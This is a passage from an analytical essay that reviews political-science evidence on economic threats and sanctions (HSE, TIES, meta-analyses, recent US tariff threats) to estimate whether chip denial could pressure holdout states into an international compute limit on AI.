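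Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, appear to find the opposite, that threats succeed less often than sanctions. They used TIES, a dataset they helped to build, which covers many senders and includes security disputes. Of 625 threats, 134 (21 per cent) succeeded before the sender acted. Senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining cases, and 93 of those targets (33 per cent) gave way.

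Much of the contradiction comes from using different denominators. Drezner divides the threats that worked by the disputes that ended without sanctions, while Morgan and Kobayashi divide by all threats. The table counts both sets of cases the same way, treating each of Drezner's disputes as having begun with a threat.

| Target gave way | 195 American disputes | 625 threats in TIES |
|---|---|---|
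| Before sanctions, as a share of all threats | 46% | 21% |
| Before sanctions, as a share of disputes that ended without them | 67% | 39% |
| After sanctions, as a share of sanctions imposed | 42% | 33% |
| At either stage, as a share of all threats | 59% | 36% |

Measured in the same way, both datasets show more success in disputes that ended at the threat. In TIES, however, the gap is only 6 points, and counting the threats raises the overall success rate from 33 to 36 per cent, far less than in the invented example. The main reason is that senders imposed nothing in 206 of the 491 cases where the threat failed. If they had carried out those threats and succeeded as often as they did elsewhere, the overall rate would have been about 47 per cent. TIES also records whether the target gave way but not why, so all of these rates may overstate how well threats work.

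Morgan and Kobayashi mainly tested whether the bargaining theory explains the pattern, and they conclude that it does not. The model predicts that a weak target will yield more readily when the issue matters a great deal to the sender, but the data show the opposite. It also predicts that senders will impose sanctions less often when the sanctions would hurt the target badly, because a target that holds out despite that threat is probably tough. In fact, senders imposed them more often. These results held when they left out trade disputes and when they counted negotiated settlements as successes.

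Morgan and Kobayashi speculate that the theory misunderstands the costs of sanctions. A government imposes sanctions by passing laws for its firms. Some firms evade these laws and others find new customers and suppliers, so most of the cost may fall in the first months. A target might hold out to see whether enforcement is serious, and once its firms have adjusted it has little reason to yield. This explanation may fit chips less well than most goods, since a buyer that loses access has few other makers to turn to.

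### Small stakes, empty threats and doubtful targets

Most of Drezner's disputes concerned matters such as import rules or fishing methods, so his rates are hard to apply to a demand that a state give up part of its AI industry. Drezner replies that changing domestic law under foreign pressure is a serious political concession, and that most of the HSE cases also involved modest demands. But HSE's third edition classifies only 43 of its 204 observations that way. His better reply is that higher stakes may lower the success rate at every stage, but most successes should still come before sanctions begin. This supports the direction of the selection effect but doesn't settle its size, which a forecast needs.

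Morgan and Kobayashi, using the TIES data, treat an issue as especially important to the sender if it concerns military action, territory or arms supplies to a third party. Their simplest model implies that a threat expected to cost the sender little succeeded about 11 per cent of the time on these issues and about 23 per cent of the time on others. A ceiling on a state's own computing is not on their list, but for a state with an AI industry it resembles an arms dispute more than a fishing dispute.

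Many of the failed threats may have been bluffs. Including bluffs in a forecast understates what a sender that always followed through could achieve. But bluffs also weaken later threats, because a target that has seen senders back down has more reason to hold out.

To work, a threat also has to change the target's mind. A government that was already sure it would face sanctions, and would rather comply than endure them, would have complied before any threat, as some governments may have done by never starting a nuclear weapons programme. The threats on record therefore went mostly to governments that either doubted the sender would impose sanctions or were willing to endure them. Threats can persuade governments that have doubts, but they do little to move those willing to endure sanctions.

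### The American tariff threats of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump has made many new threats in his second term, including tariffs tied to migration, war and territory, but there does not yet seem to be a scholarly count of how they ended. The closest is a tally by Bloomberg's economists, described in *Trump Carries Out One in Four Tariff Threats* (2026). It covers 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations between the November 2024 election and late January 2026. Trump had carried out about a quarter and had withdrawn or not yet imposed 43 per cent. He tended to retreat from the largest threats. The tally mixes trade with other demands and does not record whether the targets conceded anything, so it measures how often Trump followed through rather than how often the threats worked.

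The clearest success came in January 2025, after Colombia refused to accept American military aircraft carrying deported migrants. Trump announced a 25 per cent tariff that would double within a week, along with financial sanctions and visa bans. Colombia gave way within hours. Drezner was not surprised, as he explained in *Five Ways of Looking at Trump's Economic Coercion of Colombia*. The demand was narrow, since Colombia already took deportees on civilian flights, and more than a quarter of its exports went to the United States. The two countries were also friendly, and Colombia's president was unpopular at home.

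Threats were less successful when the demands were larger. *Coercing Peace* (Silverboard, 2026) examines three attempts to stop wars with tariffs. In July 2025 Trump threatened 100 per cent tariffs on Russia's trading partners unless Russia and Ukraine reached a peace deal by 8 August. There was no deal, and he penalised only India, with a 25 per cent tariff, sparing China, Turkey and the European Union. India's purchases of Russian oil did fall that November, but by then Washington had also sanctioned the companies that supplied most of it.

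Thailand and Cambodia agreed to a ceasefire in July 2025 after Trump threatened to block their trade deals, and both then received lower tariffs. Fighting resumed later in the year, and Silverboard judges that China did more than the United States to bring about the December truce. Trump also claims that threatening a 350 per cent tariff ended four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India denies that the United States played any part, and Silverboard gives more weight to phone calls from senior American officials than to the tariff threat. Silverboard concludes that tariffs alone did not bring peace in any of the three cases. That test is demanding, close to Pape's, and a threat could fail it and still have helped bring about the first Thai–Cambodian ceasefire.

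Some threats disappeared without a visible concession. In January 2026 Trump withdrew a proposed tariff on European countries over Greenland, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's Tariffs Do Bite But Unrealized Threats Are Stacking Up* (2026). The dispute with Canada grew. Trump's original threat, made before he took office, was about migrants and fentanyl. By July 2026 he was announcing 50 per cent tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods to punish Canada for retaliating, according to *Elbows Up*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

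These cases are too few and too recent to give a success rate, but they fit Morgan and Kobayashi's finding that a threat is considerably more likely to work if it states clearly what the target must do. Colombia could meet its demand in an afternoon, while India could not end the war in Ukraine.

### Penalties written in advance

A treaty can make its demand as clear as the one Colombia faced by setting out the ceiling, the inspections and the penalty, but the demand will necessarily be larger.

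Writing the penalty down may also make it more believable. The nearest evidence comes from the American laws behind Drezner's cases. Even though those laws set out a formal procedure, half of the environmental disputes went as far as sanctions. Many of those targets gave way within days, once they saw that the United States would apply the written rule. A treaty's members might likewise have to enforce a clause at least once before other governments took it seriously, and members have rarely used the trade bans that some environmental treaties provide against outsiders.

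Whether a penalty needs a further decision matters a great deal, because senders dropped their threats in 42 per cent of the TIES cases where the target refused. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, refusing chips to outsiders needs no vote, but sanctions against a member that broke the rules depend on the Executive Council, which would have many chances to drop a threat.

Courts in the sender's own country can also overturn a penalty. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers (CFR, *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*). Members of a compute limit would need domestic laws that can survive a legal challenge for their threats to be credible.

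Targets must also believe that yielding will end the pressure. Analysts at CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argue that the tariff campaign neglected this. CSIS's *The Emperor’s Wardrobe Malfunction* describes how governments that made deals under threat have often faced new threats when Washington was dissatisfied with the results. A treaty could do better by promising chips to any state that joins and accepts inspection, and by stating in advance when sanctions would end.

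If states believe that a penalty written into the agreement will be enforced, those that would yield to it join at the outset, and those still outside are mostly the ones willing to bear it. The penalty could then look like a failure because every holdout defies it, even though it had brought in many of the members.

A forecaster therefore needs different rates for a state that has not yet decided and a state that has already refused. If 11 per cent of undecided states yield to the threat, the TIES figure for security issues, and 30 per cent of the rest yield once the penalty takes effect, about 38 per cent yield in total. This projection combines two datasets that define success differently, and it assumes that members always impose the penalties they threaten. For a state that refused while fully expecting the penalty, the threat has already failed, so the general record supports a rate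 of at most 30 per cent.

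## Adjusting for the target: alliance, regime, trade ties and cost

The 30 per cent rate for a state that has already refused is an average over very different targets, from close allies of the sender to states at war with it. Knowing what kind of state is holding out should allow a better forecast than the average, but scholars disagree about which features of a target matter and how much.

### The target's choice

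A state that faces a penalty compares what it would lose by refusing with what it would lose by giving way. Hufbauer and colleagues call these the costs of defiance and the costs of compliance. For a compute limit, let *C* be the cost of the penalty and *p* the chance that the coalition imposes it and keeps it in place. Let *V* be the value of the AI work the state would have to stop, *R* the damage that yielding would do to its position in later disputes, and *B* the benefits of joining, such as legal access to chips. The state concedes when

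*pC* > *V* + *R* − *B*.

All of these are the government's own estimates, and it may get them wrong. *C* includes only the costs that joining would remove. Hufbauer and colleagues point out that the United States had already cut off almost all commerce with North Korea and Iran, so it had little left to withhold when it wanted them to give up their nuclear work. A government may also count only the costs that reach the people it depends on. Pape notes that under the sanctions on Rhodesia, black people's incomes fell while the white minority's standard of living rose.

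Researchers can't observe these terms directly, so they use proxies. Friendly relations with the sender suggest a low *R*, heavy trade with it suggests a high *C*, and in a democracy more of *C* may reach the government. *V*, which may be the largest term for frontier AI, is the hardest to measure.

### The sanctions paradox

Drezner's theory from the 1990s is mainly about *R*. In it, states that expect further disputes fear conceding now. Such states also care about who gains more from the present dispute, which makes the sender keener to impose sanctions and the target more reluctant to yield.

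An invented example shows both effects. Suppose sanctions would cost the target 20 units. Each government weighs its own gains and losses, but also counts a fraction *w* of the other side's gain as its own loss, and the same fraction of the other side's loss as its own gain. The fraction is 0.1 between friends and 1 between adversaries.

The sender will carry out its threat only if it prefers sanctions to dropping the matter, which means 20*w* must be more than the sanctions cost it. If the target concedes *x*, it loses *x* directly and another *wx* because the sender has gained. If it holds out, it loses 20 but gains *w* times the sender's cost, because the sender has lost too. The largest concession it will make is therefore (20 − *w* × the sender's cost) / (1 + *w*).

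| Cost of the sanctions to the sender | Target is a friend | Target is an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threat; target concedes up to 18 | Threat; target concedes up to 9.5 |
| 12 | No threat | Threat; target concedes up to 4 |

The sender threatens the adversary in both rows but gets less from it than from the friend. If the demand is all-or-nothing and would cost the target 12, the friend concedes and the adversary puts up with the sanctions.

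Drezner contrasts two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions, which nearly every trading partner enforced, cut Iraq's output to about half its pre-war level, but Iraq did not give up any Kuwaiti territory. The United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it from building settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the 1992 election, and his successor agreed to a freeze.

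He also studied Russia's pressure on the 14 other former Soviet republics. Russia made much the same demands of them all. It coerced its adversaries more often and at greater cost to itself, but its allies conceded far more. It announced its pressure on Ukraine on national television and said much less about Belarus and Central Asia. If other senders do the same, the best-known sanctions will tend to be the ones that failed.

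The theory treats the expectation of conflict as fixed, though Drezner accepts that a sanctions dispute might change it. If a treaty withholds chips from every non-member, a friendly state that loses access might not stay friendly.

### Friends, neutrals and adversaries in the HSE record

For each episode, Hufbauer and colleagues rated prior relations between sender and target as cordial, neutral or antagonistic, and classified the target as an autocracy, a democracy or something in between. The table gives the percentage of observations they scored as successes.

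| Sender's goal | Cordial | Neutral | Antagonistic | Autocracy | In between | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 50 | 68 | 13 | 39 | 50 | 69 |
| Regime change | 46 | 22 | 15 | 23 | 28 | 78 |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 20 | 33 | 0 | 33 | 11 | 25 |
| Impairing military potential | 50 | 10 | 40 | 37 | 50 | 0 |
| Other major policy change | 56 | 29 | 0 | 9 | 67 | 29 |
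| All | 46 | 33 | 19 | 28 | 34 | 47 |

Sanctions against friends succeeded more than twice as often as sanctions against adversaries. Hufbauer and colleagues think friends have more trade, aid and goodwill to lose, and worry less that a concession will weaken them in the next dispute. The gap would be wider without military force, because seven of the nine successes against adversaries involved force or the threat of it, including the two world wars, the air strikes on Libya and the no-fly zones over Iraq.

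These percentages come from small groups. For other major policy changes, the only counts that fit the published percentages and totals are 5 successes in 9 attempts against cordial targets, 5 in 17 against neutral ones and 0 in 7 against antagonistic ones. By the standard the report applied to the starting rate, a true success rate of 35 per cent is consistent with no successes in seven attempts.

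The same calculation for military impairment gives 2 successes in 4 cases against cordial targets, 1 in 10 against neutral ones and 6 in 15 against antagonistic ones. Adding the two groups gives the record for high policy goals, the category that best matches a compute limit for a state with an AI industry. In this category, sanctions succeeded in 7 of 13 cases against cordial targets (54 per cent), 6 of 27 against neutral ones (22 per cent) and 6 of 22 against antagonistic ones (27 per cent).

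Adversaries seem to yield slightly more often than neutrals here, but only because of war. All six successes against them are in the military group, where the only two successes without armed or covert pressure were against South Korea and Taiwan, both American allies. The HSE data therefore contain no case in which sanctions without such pressure won a high policy goal from an antagonistic state. That result rests on at most 16 cases, all failures, so the true success rate could be nearly 20 per cent, but it is unlikely to be as high as the 30 per cent average.

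The high success rate of sanctions against friends should also be discounted somewhat. On Drezner's theory, a sender threatens a friend only when the sanctions would hurt the sender little and the target a lot, so the cases on record are the promising ones. A treaty that penalises all non-members would instead commit members to cutting off friends they would otherwise have left alone, and they might be slow to do it.

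### Regime type and size

Overall, democracies yielded to sanctions 47 per cent of the time and autocracies 28 per cent. Hufbauer and colleagues suggest that dictators can more easily ignore the costs of defiance. Pape, however, argues that democracies may resist more, because their citizens feel personally attached to national goals and are readier to suffer for them.

Sanctions succeed more often against democracies mostly because of cases where the goal was a modest policy change or regime change. Democracies never yielded when the goal was to impair their military potential, and regimes between democracy and autocracy yielded most often to demands for other major policy changes. So a forecaster should probably not adjust the estimate for regime type when the demand is a compute limit. Political instability and economic weakness in the target also made less difference than Hufbauer and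 colleagues had expected.

In past episodes, the sender's economy was typically about 105 times as large as the target's. Within the range of these episodes, the ratio had little effect on success, even when it was 10 or less. But the record contains few large targets, so it cannot show what happens when the sender and target have economies of similar size. A middle-powers coalition that had just reached its threshold of 20 per cent of world GDP would be in roughly that position against the United States or China. Hufbauer and colleagues warn senders to expect less from sanctions on very large targets that are strong, stable, hostile and autocratic.

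### Trade ties and cost

For each target, Hufbauer and colleagues averaged the sender's share of the target's imports and its share of the target's exports. They also estimated what the sanctions cost the target as a percentage of its gross national product (GNP).

| Sender's goal | Trade share, successes | Trade share, failures | Cost, successes | Cost, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 23.1% | 18.4% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
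| Regime change | 42.5% | 37.8% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 21.5% | 29.6% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Impairing military potential | 36.9% | 21.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Other major policy change | 33.8% | 24.3% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| All | 33.2% | 29.1% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Trade ties differ little between successes and failures overall, though the gap is wider for the two high policy goals. In the book's regressions, the effect of trade ties is usually positive but seldom statistically significant. Cost differs much more. Successful sanctions cost the target about twice as much as failed ones, and nearly eight times as much when the goal was another major policy change. These averages leave out the sanctions on Iraq, whose extreme costs would have swamped the rest.

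Pape denies that higher costs make targets more likely to concede. He divided the 85 cases he accepts as genuine sanctions at a loss of 4.6 per cent of GNP, the point most favourable to the theory he was testing. Counting undecided cases as successes, he found 2 successes among the 8 cases above the line (25 per cent) and 5 among the 77 below it (6 per cent). The second count seems to be one short, since his own list gives 6 successes in 77 (8 per cent). Nepal and Lesotho, the two successes above the line, had the smallest losses of the eight, so a slightly higher line would leave no successes above it. A regression found no significant relationship between GNP loss and success.

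This disagreement mostly repeats the earlier one about what counts as a success. Hufbauer and colleagues had scored six of the same eight cases as successes, including Iran in 1951, Rhodesia, Suriname and Biafra, whose outcomes Pape attributes to coups, guerrillas or conquest. Costly sanctions often went with outcomes the sender wanted, but also with violence, and the HSE averages cannot separate the effect of cost from that of violence. Pape's regression, by contrast, could easily miss a real effect of cost because it has only five clear successes.

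Iraq is his strongest evidence. It lost 48 per cent of its GNP for more than five years without giving way, because *V* and *R* in the inequality were too large. This suggests that no plausible economic cost is enough for some governments.

GNP is also a poor measure of the harm done by chip denial. A country cut off from AI chips could lose most of its ability to train advanced models with little immediate effect on national income. Pape measures economic sanctions by GNP loss, but he measures economic warfare, which is closer to chip denial, by the change in the target's military production. The equivalent here would be the computing power the holdout had to do without.

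### Which findings survive retesting

Studies can disagree about whether alliances matter because they control for different things. To address this, *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) ran a regression for every possible combination of 18 factors that earlier scholars had proposed, 262,143 models in all. It used 842 cases from TIES and counted a case as a success if the target gave way at least partly or the two sides negotiated a settlement. A factor is robust if its effect keeps the same sign and remains statistically significant whatever else is in the model.

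Two of the 18 factors were robust at every stage of a dispute. Sanctions and threats worked more often when the costs to the target were severe and when the senders acted through an international institution. Formal alliance and long-standing rivalry had no systematic effect overall, contrary to Drezner's theory. Once in place, sanctions worked more often against targets that depended on trade with the sender, though this effect was significant in only about half the models. Trade dependence made no clear difference to threats. Democratic targets were, if anything, less likely to yield to threats, the reverse of the HSE pattern.

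The result on cost is the best evidence against Pape, but it may be biased. TIES coders rate costs as severe or not, often from news reports, and those who know that the target gave way may be more inclined to call its costs severe. The result on alliances may arise because a formal alliance is a crude measure of friendship. Many states on good terms have no defence treaty with each other.

Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, pooled 334 published estimates from 37 studies. Their main concern was publication bias. If journals prefer striking results, an imprecise study is likely to be published only when it finds a large effect, so the least precise studies will report the largest effects. Researchers can measure that pattern and correct for it.

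Demena and van Bergeijk found modest to substantial bias, but trade ties and good prior relations still raised the chance of success after they corrected for it. The effects were smaller in studies using TIES than in those using HSE. The effects were also larger where researchers graded relations from antagonistic to cordial instead of dividing states into friends and others, which may help to explain why Bapat and colleagues found no effect.

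An earlier version of the project reached the opposite conclusion. *Does research on economic sanctions suffer from publication bias?* (Demena, Benalcazar Jativa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 36 studies and found that neither trade ties nor prior relations had a significant effect after correcting for publication bias. The 2025 paper extended the dataset and added many controls for how each study was done, such as its data source and statistical method. The effect is not secure, because nearly the same studies yield a significant effect under one set of choices and none under another. The studies are also not independent checks on the HSE record, since about 69 per cent of the estimates for prior relations come from HSE data.

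### How far to move the estimate

Prior relations deserve the largest adjustment. Demena and van Bergeijk's preferred estimate of their effect is 0.695 for each step on a three-point scale from adversary to friend. If this is a logit coefficient, each step towards friendship roughly doubles the odds of success. If a neutral target has a 30 per cent chance of yielding, a friend would have 46 per cent and an adversary 18 per cent. These are almost exactly the overall HSE rates.

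The TIES results and the 2021 meta-analysis point to a weaker effect or none, so it seems sensible to make only about half the adjustment, which gives 38 per cent for a friend and 23 per cent for an adversary. Both figures are projected from other kinds of dispute and count partial concessions as successes. The figure for adversaries also includes cases backed by military force. If the coalition does not threaten force, 10 per cent or less is easier to defend for an adversary, because HSE records no success on a high policy goal in such cases.

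Cost should also change the estimate, but only when the coalition can impose a high one. A penalty that costs the holdout well under 1 per cent of its GNP resembles the failures in both high-goal groups. Trade ties matter mostly because they make a high cost possible, and friends tend to trade more with each other, so a forecaster who raised the estimate separately for friendship, trade ties and high cost would count the same advantage several times.

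### A holdout that expects to win

None of these adjustments accounts for *V*, the value of what the target would give up. Pape suggests sanctions should work best in minor disputes that do not affect the target's territory, security or wealth, or its government's hold on power. Frontier AI could affect all of these except perhaps territory. Even the middle-powers drafters doubt that isolating a superpower would always be enough.

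A government's private guess about its chance of gaining an advantage from AI can matter more than anything the sanctions datasets measure. As a rough illustration, suppose a penalty costs a holdout 5.5 per cent of a year's output every year, the HSE average for successful sanctions over other major policy changes, and the government is certain that it will last five years. The total is 27.5 per cent of a year's output. If the government thinks unrestricted AI work has a one in ten chance of winning it an advantage worth three years' output, the work is worth 30 per cent of a year's output to it, and it refuses. If it puts the chance at one in twenty, the work is worth 15 per cent, and it concedes, provided that *R* is small.

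That guess may also change over time. The middle-powers drafters argue that diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if the agreement comes early. Once AI systems do more of the research themselves, a superpower may become confident that it can win, and the same penalty would no longer be enough. The success rate could therefore be higher in an agreement's first year than five years later, even if the coalition had grown by then.

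Chip denial has an advantage over other penalties here because it affects both sides of the inequality, imposing a cost and making the holdout less likely to win. If losing its chip supply cut the government's chance of winning from one in ten to one in twenty-five, the AI work would be worth only 12 per cent of a year's output, and conceding would be the better choice. This works only if the holdout cannot replace the chips and believes that it cannot.

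A compute limit can also bind the states that impose the penalty, which few sanctions do. In the adversaries example, the target counts a one-sided concession of 12 as a loss of 24, because it treats the sender's gain as a further loss. If the sender also loses 12 by accepting the limit, the target counts that as a gain, which offsets its own loss. The target might then sign without any penalty if it trusted the inspectors and thought the losses were equal.

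A treaty between the United States and China could offer each side this kind of exchange. A coalition of middle powers could not offer much of it to the first superpower it approached, because its members have little frontier AI to give up. That superpower would also have to stop while its rival carried on, so its *V* and *R* would be highest when the coalition was weakest.

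## Adjusting for the coalition: cooperation, evasion and outside help

Sanctions have not reliably succeeded more often when more countries imposed them. Drafters of compute limits still want as many members as possible, because a holdout that can buy from nobody should feel more pressure than one that has lost a single supplier. Political scientists have offered several explanations for why larger coalitions don't reliably do better, and these matter for a coalition that would have to hold together for years.

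### Cooperation in successes and failures

Hufbauer and colleagues rated the help other countries gave the main sender from 1 (none) to 4 (significant), and the cost to the sender from 1 (a net gain) to 4 (a major loss). They also recorded whether another government gave the target offsetting help and whether an international organisation backed the sanctions, counting only organisations to which both sender and target belonged. Each cell below gives the figure for successes first, then the figure for failures.

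| Sender's goal | Cooperation with sender | Organisation's backing | Outside help to target | Cost to sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 1.5 / 1.9 | 9% / 10% | 9% / 10% | 1.7 / 1.9 |
| Regime change | 2.0 / 2.2 | 24% / 25% | 16% / 22% | 1.6 / 1.7 |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 2.5 / 2.2 | 50% / 47% | 0% / 27% | 1.8 / 1.9 |
| Impairing military potential | 2.9 / 2.4 | 22% / 10% | 11% / 25% | 2.9 / 2.4 |
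| Other major policy change | 2.5 / 1.8 | 30% / 22% | 10% / 35% | 1.9 / 2.4 |
| All | 2.1 / 2.1 | 21% / 22% | 11% / 23% | 1.9 / 2.0 |

Overall, successful and failed sanctions had the same average level of cooperation. In the second edition, the successes had less cooperation than the failures. Hufbauer and colleagues point out that a sender looks for allies mainly when its goal is ambitious, and ambitious goals usually fail anyway. They also think a sender may have to weaken or delay its sanctions to get its allies to agree.

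For the two high policy goals, successful sanctions had much more cooperation than failed ones. The world wars, when the Allies cooperated closely and won, may explain some of the gap in the military group. They cannot explain the larger gap for other major policy changes. Still, broad support was often not enough. The Arab League's boycott of Israel failed, and so did the American and UN sanctions meant to restore democracy in Haiti.

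### Why coalitions come apart

Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, tested three explanations on the second-edition HSE cases. One is that senders recruit allies for the disputes in which the target is least willing to yield. If so, cooperation should be more common in disputes over territory or between hostile states, and sanctions should last longer when senders cooperate. He found no significant link between cooperation and any of these factors.

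Another possibility is that the agreement holding the senders together prevents a deal with the target. The United States won UN support over Kuwait by appealing to sovereignty, so it could not accept Iraq's offer in late 1990 to withdraw from all of Kuwait except two islands. But sovereignty disputes did not attract significantly more support from international organisations than other disputes, and sanctions in them did not last longer.

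That left enforcement, which can fail because private firms trade illegally with the target or because member governments go back on their promises. Drezner found that the target's losses rose with cooperation, from about 1 per cent of GNP with a lone sender to more than 3 per cent with significant cooperation, whether or not an organisation was involved. Smuggling therefore did not cancel the economic effect, and he concluded that the main problem was governments backing out.

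His best example is the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced it, the other main exporters promised to limit their own sales. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and then Canada followed with larger sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

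A target that expects the coalition to collapse has good reason to wait. Consistent with this, Drezner found that cooperation without an international organisation's backing was associated with significantly smaller concessions than sanctions by one country. When an organisation backed the sanctions, more cooperation was associated with larger concessions. Organisations can pay wavering members, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq, and can reassure each member that the others are still enforcing the sanctions. They also help a government resist pressure from its own exporters to quit, because quitting would damage the organisation as well as the sanctions.

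Drezner's coefficients imply very large effects. If a lone sender had a 30 per cent chance of success, the strongest cooperation would cut it to about 4 per cent without an organisation and raise it to a little over half with one. Most of that increase comes from greater economic damage. With damage held constant, the chance would rise only to about 36 per cent. Only 10 of the 110 observations had significant cooperation, so forecasters should not use these figures directly.

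Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, studied how sanctions coalitions form. Usually one state leads, and the others would rather let it bear the costs. The leader can threaten them or offer side payments, but this works only if they believe it will follow through. Across 99 cases since 1945, Martin found more cooperation where the leader chose sanctions that were costly to itself. Martin (1992), in *Coercive Cooperation*, names the leader's willingness to bear costs and the involvement of international institutions as the two main sources of credibility.

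The United States' threat against its allies in 1982 lacked that kind of credibility. Washington threatened a trade war to make NATO allies join its sanctions over martial law in Poland, which included an embargo on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The allies had reason to doubt the threat, because American companies lobbied against the sanctions, members of Congress introduced bills to end them, and the same administration had resumed grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that forcing other countries' firms to obey a sender's sanctions seldom works, and note that Britain and others passed laws to block such demands.

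The HSE figures on sender cost are consistent with Martin's argument, which explains cooperation rather than success. Sanctions that are costly to the sender may attract allies and still fail to change the target's policy.

### The retests with TIES

Bapat and Morgan (2009) repeated the comparison with TIES data and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. The difference depended on how many issues were in dispute and whether an international institution was involved. With several issues in dispute, a target can split the coalition by offering each sender a different concession, unless an institution holds the senders to a common position.

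A compute limit could confine its demand to a single issue, but governments may bring in others. The Trump administration has bargained with export controls in trade talks with China, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. If coalition members traded chip access for tariff cuts or mineral supplies, the holdout could make separate offers to each of them.

The later study by Bapat and colleagues found that the backing of an international institution was one of the two robust factors. It found no systematic effect from having more than one sender or from the cost to the senders. These results fit Drezner's finding that the institution matters more than the number of states.

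This evidence deserves slightly less weight than it first appears to. Senders may take a dispute to an institution because their position already has wide support, and the HSE tables show no overall advantage. The HSE measure also covers only targets that belonged to the organisation, so it is better evidence about a member that cheats than about a state that never joined. The third release of *The Global Sanctions Data Base* would allow a further test, because it marks its 1,325 cases, which run to 2022, as unilateral or multilateral.

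Consensus rules can also let one member block an institution's decisions. SIPRI describes four groups of supplier states that coordinate export controls by consensus. Russia belongs to three of them, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with military uses, and it has been vetoing additions to their control lists. Members have instead adopted controls on semiconductors and quantum computers separately. A compute treaty would have the same weakness if it needed a state's consent to act against that state.

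### Black knights and commercial sanctions-busters

A coalition can stay united and still fail if outsiders replace what it withholds. Hufbauer and colleagues call a government that gives a target this kind of support a black knight. The political scientist Bryan Early distinguishes two motives. Some governments send aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba, but such aid is expensive and therefore rare. More often, firms in a third country trade with the target because sanctions have made the business profitable, and their government lets them.

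Early's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) summarises his tests on nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. In any given year, a single country that traded heavily with the target made success 30 per cent less likely and made Washington 7 per cent more likely to give up. An increase of around $230 million in the target's foreign aid made success about 9 per cent less likely.

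The 30 per cent reduction is relative to the chance of success in that year. Suppose sanctions have a 7 per cent chance of succeeding each year, or about 30 per cent over five years. With one such trading partner throughout, the annual chance falls to 4.9 per cent and the five-year chance to 22 per cent.

The HSE percentages suggest a bigger effect for high policy goals. They imply 2 successes in 15 observations where the target received outside help (13 per cent), against 17 in 47 where it did not (36 per cent). With so few cases, the true gap could be much smaller. Causation also runs both ways, because a target that resists for years has more time to find a protector. Cases with a black knight lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six for the rest.

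America's closest military allies were far more likely than other countries to trade heavily with countries under US sanctions. Early's *Busted Sanctions* describes how the United Arab Emirates became Iran's main trading hub, and how the trade grew after the Emirates formed an alliance with the United States in 1994. In the summer of 2012, Turkey, a NATO member, was sending Iran large amounts of gold in exchange for natural gas. After those exports attracted publicity, Turkish gold exports to the Emirates jumped from $7 million to $1.9 billion within a month. A friendly government may therefore be no more reliable than a neutral one if its traders stand to gain.

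### Technology sanctions on Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, among others, restricted sales of chips and other technology to Russia. That group included nearly all the leading chip suppliers. China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates did not join. Restricted chips kept reaching Russia through companies in third countries, though buyers generally paid more for them.

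Russia was still fighting in mid-2026, and the European Union's discussions of export controls still centred on keeping European technology out of Russian weapons, according to SIPRI. The restrictions have not coerced Russia into ending the war, but they may have had some effect as denial, because higher prices and unreliable supplies make weapons harder to produce.

Higher prices would matter less to a rich government that wanted to train AI. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, 10,000 of them cost roughly $310 million, and a large economy could still afford them if evasion doubled the price. The number of chips that get through matters more, and a low ceiling on training compute could be defeated by far fewer chips than a high one. Running at half their peak rate, 100 H100s would take about four months to reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues. The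 same chips would need more than thirty years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which 10,000 chips could reach in four months.

Russia's weapons makers could also use many ordinary chips, which are plentiful and made by many companies. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so a coalition could in principle track them much more closely.

### A coalition of chip suppliers

Belfield's scheme needs only five suppliers, far fewer than an oil or grain embargo would. Drezner expects small coalitions to be steadier because members can watch each other more easily and departures are more noticeable. The five suppliers' products are also harder to replace than oil or grain. Argentina's grain sales to the Soviet Union directly replaced American grain, but if the Netherlands resumed selling lithography machines to a holdout, the holdout would still need chip designs, memory and a skilled manufacturer.

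This protection is weaker against a holdout that already has its own chip designers and factories. Such a state might need only better machines or faster memory, and one defecting supplier could provide them. Finished chips are another weak point, because any country that has bought them can resell them or rent out their computing power. The five suppliers would therefore also need their large customers to cooperate.

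Each supplier would also bear losses concentrated in a few large companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Hufbauer and colleagues advise senders to avoid concentrated losses, because the injured firms lobby to end the sanctions. A target can add to these losses by retaliating, as China has done with its controls on critical minerals. By Martin's reasoning, Washington would find it hard to ask the Dutch and Koreans to give up sales while it licensed Nvidia's.

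Some American legislators would rather pressure partner countries than negotiate with them. SIPRI reports that the proposed MATCH Act aims to apply American restrictions to those countries' exports of chipmaking equipment, and that some observers expect it to fail unless Washington returns to negotiating. The pipeline dispute also suggests that pressure on partners is likely to fail without negotiation.

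Which states stayed outside would matter most. If the United States and China were both members, no remaining state could supply a holdout with large numbers of advanced chips. If China stayed outside, it could become a black knight, supplying every other holdout as its chip industry grew.

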